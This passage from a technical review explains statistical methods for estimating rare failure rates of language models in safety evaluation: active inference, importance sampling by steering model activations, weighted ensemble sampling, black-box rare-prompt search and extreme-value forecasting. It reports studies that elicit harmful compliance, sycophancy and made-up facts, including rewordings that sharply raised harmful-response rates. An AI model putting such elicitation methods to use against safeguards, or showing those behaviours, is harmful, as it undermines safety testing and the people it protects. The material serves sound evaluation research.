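Evaluators don't know the true size of the errors before testing, so they have to rely on the predictor's uncertainty. For pass/fail outcomes, Zrnic and Candès measure that uncertainty by how close the predicted probability is to 50%. In the running example, a bottom scenario with a 1% predicted chance of failure would have an inclusion probability of only 0.8%. If the evaluator happened to test the one that fails, that result would add 12 points to the estimate.

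They fix this by mixing these probabilities with uniform ones. With a half-and-half mixture and 100 tests for 1,000 scenarios, every scenario has at least a 5% chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 20. The failure in the bottom group would then add only 1.8 points. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum probability in active testing.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, show that adaptive sampling can give imprecise estimates without enough protection against unreliable measures of uncertainty. They estimated approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from a survey after the 2020 US election, using a predictor trained on little data. Choosing respondents by the predictor's uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them at random. In three text-labeling tasks, they used GPT-4o's stated confidence in its own labels to decide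 which texts people should check. GPT-4o was often overconfident, so some texts had a very small chance of selection, and the confidence intervals were often wide.

They solve this by choosing the mixture from data. The evaluator first labels a small batch to estimate how large the prediction errors are, then picks the blend of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling that should give the lowest variance, allowing for mistakes in those estimates. When little is known about the errors, the blend stays close to uniform. In their experiments, the blend was almost never worse than either method alone, although the result is sensitive to how large a mistake the evaluator allows for. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the same weakness by learning a rule that changes selection probabilities smoothly with the uncertainty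 scores.

### Using earlier models' results to choose the questions

Language-model benchmarks are a good source of predictions because many earlier models have already answered the same questions. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) use these records to predict which questions a new model will get right, and they update the predictions as it answers. Their method selects questions partly to reduce the variance of the estimate and partly to learn more about the new model. On two collections of benchmarks, its confidence intervals were as narrow as those from random sampling with up to five times as many questions.

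The method draws questions directly from a fixed pool, using an extension of active inference that *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) tests on seven datasets. Two of these are collections of language-model benchmarks, each with results from about 2,200 models. A new set of safety tests may not have results from so many earlier models. A new model may also fail in ways that earlier ones did not. This would make the predictions less useful and the intervals wider, but it would not bias the estimate as long as every question had a chance of being drawn.

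Evaluators who test adaptively may also be tempted to stop as soon as they like the result. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when the number of tests is fixed in advance. An evaluator who checks it after every test, and stops the first time the failure rate appears to be below some limit, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with at least the stated probability, all contain the true value. This guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops and however poor the predictions are.

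## Estimating the rate of rare failures

In the running example, 14.1% of scenarios fail, so even a small random sample contains some failures. A model that is ready for release should fail far less often, which makes the low-scoring part of the pool harder to measure and more important. Suppose a predictor flags 0.1% of a model's conversations, and that 20% of the flagged conversations fail, compared with 0.05% of the others, or 1 in 2,000.

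| Part of the traffic | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Not flagged | 999,000 | 0.05% | about 500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | about 700 |

Flagged conversations fail 400 times as often as unflagged ones, so the predictor is very good at identifying risky conversations. But about 71% of the failures come from unflagged conversations, because there are 999 times as many of them.

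### How much a run of passes can show

If the evaluator tests 300 unflagged conversations at random, there is an 86% chance that they all pass. At a failure rate of r, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is approximately:

**upper limit = 3/n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 passes, the evaluator can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is 20 times the true rate. The predictor's true recall is 29%, but it would be 2% if the unflagged conversations failed at a rate of 1%, or about 10,000 failures per million, and 100% if they never failed.

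To estimate the rate rather than just put an upper bound on it, the evaluator needs to observe failures. The standard error, as a share of the rate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 200,000 tests of unflagged conversations. Using the predictor to allocate the tests helps only a little. With 10,000 tests, Neyman allocation would put about 98% of them in the unflagged part and give a standard error of about 32% of the overall rate, compared with 38% for uniform sampling, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation.

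### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 could mean that 1 prompt in 2,000 always causes the failure, or that every prompt causes it in 1 of 2,000 responses. In the first case, the evaluator has to try more prompts, because repeating the same ones doesn't help. In the second, the evaluator can estimate the rate by repeating a handful of prompts.

Sampling many responses to the same request reveals many failures that a single response misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared one response per request with 10,000, testing five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreaks.

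| Model | Requests with a harmful response, 1 try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from a change in settings. The model always picked the most likely next token (a word or word fragment) for the single response, while the 10,000 responses were random samples. The automatic grader's mistakes also matter more with so many responses. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe responses, it will flag at least one response for 63% of the prompts whose responses are all safe.

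A few clean responses therefore say little about a prompt. Five in a row show only that it fails less than 45% of the time, and 150 in a row show only that it fails less than about 2% of the time. (The rule of three is too rough for five tests, so the 45% comes from the exact formula.)

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common during testing and then corrects the estimate for the increase. For a single prompt, the model gives response x with probability p(x), and h(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability P is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible responses. Sampling directly from the model produces one failure per 1/P responses on average.

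Suppose the evaluator instead draws responses from another distribution q, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

**P = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)**

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from q, so the evaluator can estimate it from n such responses:

**estimated P = (1/n) × Σ wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)**

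A response that the proposal q makes 100 times as likely as the model does counts for one hundredth. The estimate is unbiased if q gives some probability to every failure the model can produce. Failures with zero probability under q are never sampled, so weighting can't account for them, just as it can't account for the untested middle of a ranking. For a language model, if token probabilities are available under both the model and q, the evaluator can multiply them to get a response's probability under each, then divide the model's probability by q's to get the weight.

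The variance of the estimate is:

**variance = (1/n) × [Σ p(x)²h(x)/q(x) − P²]**

The variance of the estimate falls to zero when q(x) = p(x)h(x)/P. This ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the model does, and every weight equals P, so one response would give P exactly. But building it requires already knowing P. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same circularity for methods that steer a response as the model writes it. The ideal guide for these methods is the chance that the unfinished response will end in failure, and before the first token that chance is P.

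### When one failure dominates the estimate

A proposal can produce many failures and still give a bad estimate if they are mostly the wrong kind. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of its responses to a prompt, and a fifth of these failures are blatant while the rest are subtle. The evaluator's proposal produces blatant failures 40% of the time but subtle ones only 0.1% of the time.

| Kind of failure | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
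|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 0.02% | 40% | 0.0005 |
| Subtle | 0.08% | 0.1% | 0.8 |

In 500 draws, the evaluator gets about 200 blatant failures, which together add 0.02% to the estimate. Each subtle failure adds 0.8/500, or 0.16%.

A common check on the weights is the effective sample size, which for the failures in a sample is:

**effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²**

It equals the number of failures if they all have the same weight, and is close to 1 if one failure has nearly all the weight.

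| Subtle failures drawn | Chance | Estimated failure rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.18% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.34% | 2.3 |

These estimates average to the true rate of 0.1%, but the most likely estimate is only a fifth of that. A low effective sample size is a good warning that an estimate is unreliable, but a high one can be misleading because the formula uses only the failures the evaluator found. Direct sampling with 500 draws would also miss every failure 61% of the time, but an evaluator who found no failures in 500 draws would not mistake that result for a precise estimate.

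Drawing half of the responses from the original model keeps every weight at or below 2, because the combined distribution gives each response at least half its original probability. Mixing in uniform sampling limits the weights in active inference in a similar way. This protects against a proposal that makes some failures much rarer than they are in the model. In this example, however, it would raise the chance of drawing no subtle failures in 500 responses from 61% to 64%, because the proposal already makes them slightly more common than the model does.

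### Importance sampling on language models

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by altering the model's internal activity so that harmful responses become more common, without retraining it. To keep the importance weights manageable, they blend the altered model's predictions with the original's for each token, then let the original model finish the response. Tokens the original model writes alone do not affect the weight because they have the same probability under the original model and the proposal. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts, then use the same proposal for every prompt.

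On the StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per prompt generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct ones. They report that the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked on sycophancy and made-up facts, which ordinary questions can trigger, and helped more with sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

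The comparison leaves out prompts for which the 10,000 direct responses contained no failure, although importance sampling should be most useful on these. Leaving them out also inflates the direct estimates used as the benchmark for the remaining prompts. If a prompt produces a failure once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. When it does, the direct estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true rate.

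An accurate estimate for one prompt may also not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from less than 1 in a million to 19% for the most harmful rewording.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested proposals against much better reference data. They drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. The behaviors were easy to detect automatically, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, and had probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Xun and colleagues cite a result that gives the number of draws an accurate estimate needs, under mild conditions:

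**draws needed ≈ e^D / (share of the proposal's responses that show the behavior)**

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the proposal's examples of the behavior cover the model's own. If 10% of the proposal's responses show the behavior, estimation takes about 200 draws when D = 3 and about 220,000 when D = 10. With too few draws, the estimate is likely to be too low.

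Their results fit this pattern. They used 960 draws for each estimate. For proposals that needed fewer draws than that, the median estimate was about 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated the rate, and the error grew with the number of draws needed. Estimates from proposals that used specially chosen instructions to the model were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90.

Angell and colleagues' method of altering the model reached the required 10% share on only 12 of the 21 tasks. In one swearing task, it produced near-gibberish that included the swear word. The original model would almost never write such a response, so it gets almost no weight in the estimate. The method may suit harmful requests better than these behaviors. Xun and colleagues did find that blending with the original model improved every kind of proposal they tried it on, which supports that part of the design.

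Training the model on real examples of the behavior was the most accurate approach, but it took about 4 million model runs per task and was still wrong by a factor of about four on average. An evaluator who only wants the rate would do better to count examples in the same number of direct samples, which would contain about 40 even on the rarest task, enough to estimate its rate to within about 16%.

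### Weighted ensemble sampling

Another way to find more failures is to keep the original model but spend more of the budget on responses that start badly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method from molecular simulation. It works in four steps:

1. The model begins many responses at once, each with an equal weight, and pauses after a set number of tokens.
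2. The evaluator sorts the unfinished responses into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
3. The evaluator copies responses in small groups and drops some in large ones, until the groups are about equal in size. Each group's total weight stays the same and is shared equally among its members.
4. The model continues from there, and the process repeats until the responses are complete. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures.

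Suppose 4 of 100 unfinished responses look risky. After regrouping, there are 50 copies of these 4 and 50 responses from the other 96. The risky copies have a total weight of 0.04, or 0.0008 each. If 5 risky copies fail and no other response does, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4%. With only the 4 original risky responses, each with a 10% chance of failing, the evaluator would probably have seen no failures.

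The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, because the original model writes every token. The weights are also bounded. With two groups of 50, no weight can exceed 1/50, which is twice the weight of a response in direct sampling. Poor grouping can still make the estimate less precise, and copies of the same opening are not independent evidence.

Liu, Didier and colleagues tested this on toxic endings that a tiny language model wrote for children's stories. For one story opening, they ran each method 40 times with 14,336 responses per run. The figures below are failures per 100,000 responses, and the spread for direct sampling is calculated from its formula.

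| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, two best versions | 1.25 and 1.29 | 2.1 and 2.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.8 |
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 |
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 |

The best versions group responses by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. They matched the precision of direct sampling that used about twice as many responses. This gain is modest, and a single run's typical error was still larger than the failure rate itself. The average estimates don't show which method is more accurate, because the reference value of 1.24 comes from only about 13 failures in a million direct samples.

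They also ran the methods on Llama 3.1 8B with StrongREJECT requests. In the illegal goods category, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 0.25%. Importance sampling gave 0.57%, with an effective sample size of 1.00, and weighted ensemble sampling gave 0.31%, with an effective sample size of 1.59. Both effective sample sizes, which count failures, are too small for these two estimates to be reliable.

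The importance sampling in this comparison may have been poorly tuned. Only 0.39% of the proposal's responses in this category were failures. The proposal is supposed to fail more often than the original model, but in the disinformation category it failed slightly less often, 2.3% against 2.6%.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 per 100,000. When they reused the old samples, importance sampling was off by 58%, because its proposal was designed for the original definition and rarely produced the newly included failures. The weighted ensembles that used internal activity were off by 1% to 2%. Evaluators who expect to revise the grading rules may prefer to sample from the original model.

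### Rare prompts in black-box models

Outside evaluators usually can't see or alter a commercial model's internal activity. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present RareTrap, a method that searches for rare prompts and needs only responses from the commercial model. It generates artificial prompts by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model. Because the random numbers follow a known distribution, the prompts do too.

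RareTrap expresses one small probability as the product of several larger ones. The evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe responses, and randomly changes them to build a new set of 1,000 prompts whose responses are all at least as severe as the mildest of those 100. Repeating this moves the set toward the target severity. If it takes three steps and a third of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 1 in 3,000.

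Eshra and colleagues used it to find prompts that make models write far too much. After 1,900 tests, they estimated a 1.31% probability that GPT-5.4 at very high reasoning effort would give a response of at least 20,000 tokens. After 3,700 tests, they estimated a probability of 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Testing 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one such response from Claude.

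These estimates do not describe ordinary use, since few people type random strings of tokens. Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models on the same prompts, but the comparison still depends on which prompts are chosen. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. In four cases, the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling, and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, such as length, because with only a pass or fail, the evaluator could not tell which passing prompts came closest to failing.

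### How to score an estimate of a very small probability

Researchers comparing these methods need a measure of error, and the usual measures work poorly for tiny probabilities. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, squared error penalizes an estimate of 1 in a million 81 times as heavily as an estimate of zero, even though zero is the worse mistake for safety. Squaring the difference between the logarithms gives a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate the same penalty, but the penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite.

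Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is:

**loss = ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p**

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. When α is above about 1.5, underestimating by a given factor produces a larger loss than overestimating by that factor. At α = 2 and ε = 0, a tenfold underestimate produces nearly five times the loss of a tenfold overestimate. The loss is also proper, meaning that adjusting an honest estimate up or down can't improve its expected score. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu weight each loss so that the same relative error counts about equally for every event.

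They used it to estimate how often a random prompt makes a small model output a particular rare token, a problem taken from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025). Wu and Hilton had found that importance sampling, which searched for prompts that produce the token, gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's ordinary outputs.

Parulekar and Liu tested methods on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using reference values from about 4 billion random prompts. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no suitable prompt and returned zero. An extrapolation method never returned zero but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which searches step by step through the model's internal activity, was less biased. It scored best or nearly tied for best when underestimates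 and overestimates counted equally, but the extrapolation method scored best when underestimates counted for much more. The models had only one to four layers, so the ranking may not carry over to larger ones. An evaluator choosing a method for a safety decision should still decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before looking at the scores.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

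Using only the top of the range can be justified when the evaluator wants to know how bad the worst case will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a given behavior. It then uses the ten highest values in a test set to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

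The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

**score = −log(−log p)**

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in roughly a straight line once the score is high enough. The forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. On that line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt. If the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst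 of 100,000.

The rest of the prompts hardly matter to this forecast, because the maximum depends only on the upper end of the distribution. But the evaluator still has to draw a random set and measure every prompt in it, because a prompt's place on the line depends on its rank, such as third most dangerous of 1,000. If the evaluator used a predictor to choose which prompts to measure, they could miss a more dangerous one and get the ranks wrong.

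The forecast also assumes that the test set is large enough to show the shape of the upper end, and that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would violate the second assumption.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

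Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of responses, but it leaves out other ways to cause the same harm. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace this measure. They split their 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the worst case among the rest. If F is the share of evaluation prompts at or below some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close, although rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups, which makes prediction easier.

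A later analysis, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that the method of Jones and colleagues typically overestimates risk, which is the safer direction. The method can underestimate risk when the test set contains no example of a rare but very dangerous kind of prompt. The paper proposes training models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which reduced forecast errors in two small experiments. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which studies the same kind of training, cautions that total error may shrink only because separate errors cancel out.

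Prompts other than the worst one also add to the overall risk. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the highest elicitation probability is tiny, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. To forecast this overall risk, Jones and colleagues combine the extended line with the measured probabilities of all the other prompts.

### Ranking prompts for repeated tests

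An evaluator who wants examples to fix can skip estimating the rate and look for the prompts most likely to fail if tried again. Broadwater and Broadwater did this by ranking AIRBench prompts that had produced five clean responses. The top tenth of the ranking contained about a quarter of the hidden failures for Qwen 2.5 7B and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. Gemma's overall rate of unsafe responses was 0.63% with either 5 or 150 responses per prompt, but the number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 84 with 5 responses to 290 with 150.

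Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed is much simpler than training a classifier and did nearly as well. It found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection for Qwen and 1.7 times as many for Gemma, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 for the trained classifier. An evaluator who knows of a few failures could therefore start by testing similar prompts.

Broadwater and Broadwater use the scores only to set priorities, not as failure probabilities. Some of the failures they found may be grading errors. On 200 responses, the automatic grader agreed with a human 80% of the time, and the human disagreed with 19% of the grader's failure labels. A developer can check each failure by reading it, but to estimate the failure rate, an evaluator would also need to sample the lower-ranked prompts and estimate how many failures the grader had missed.
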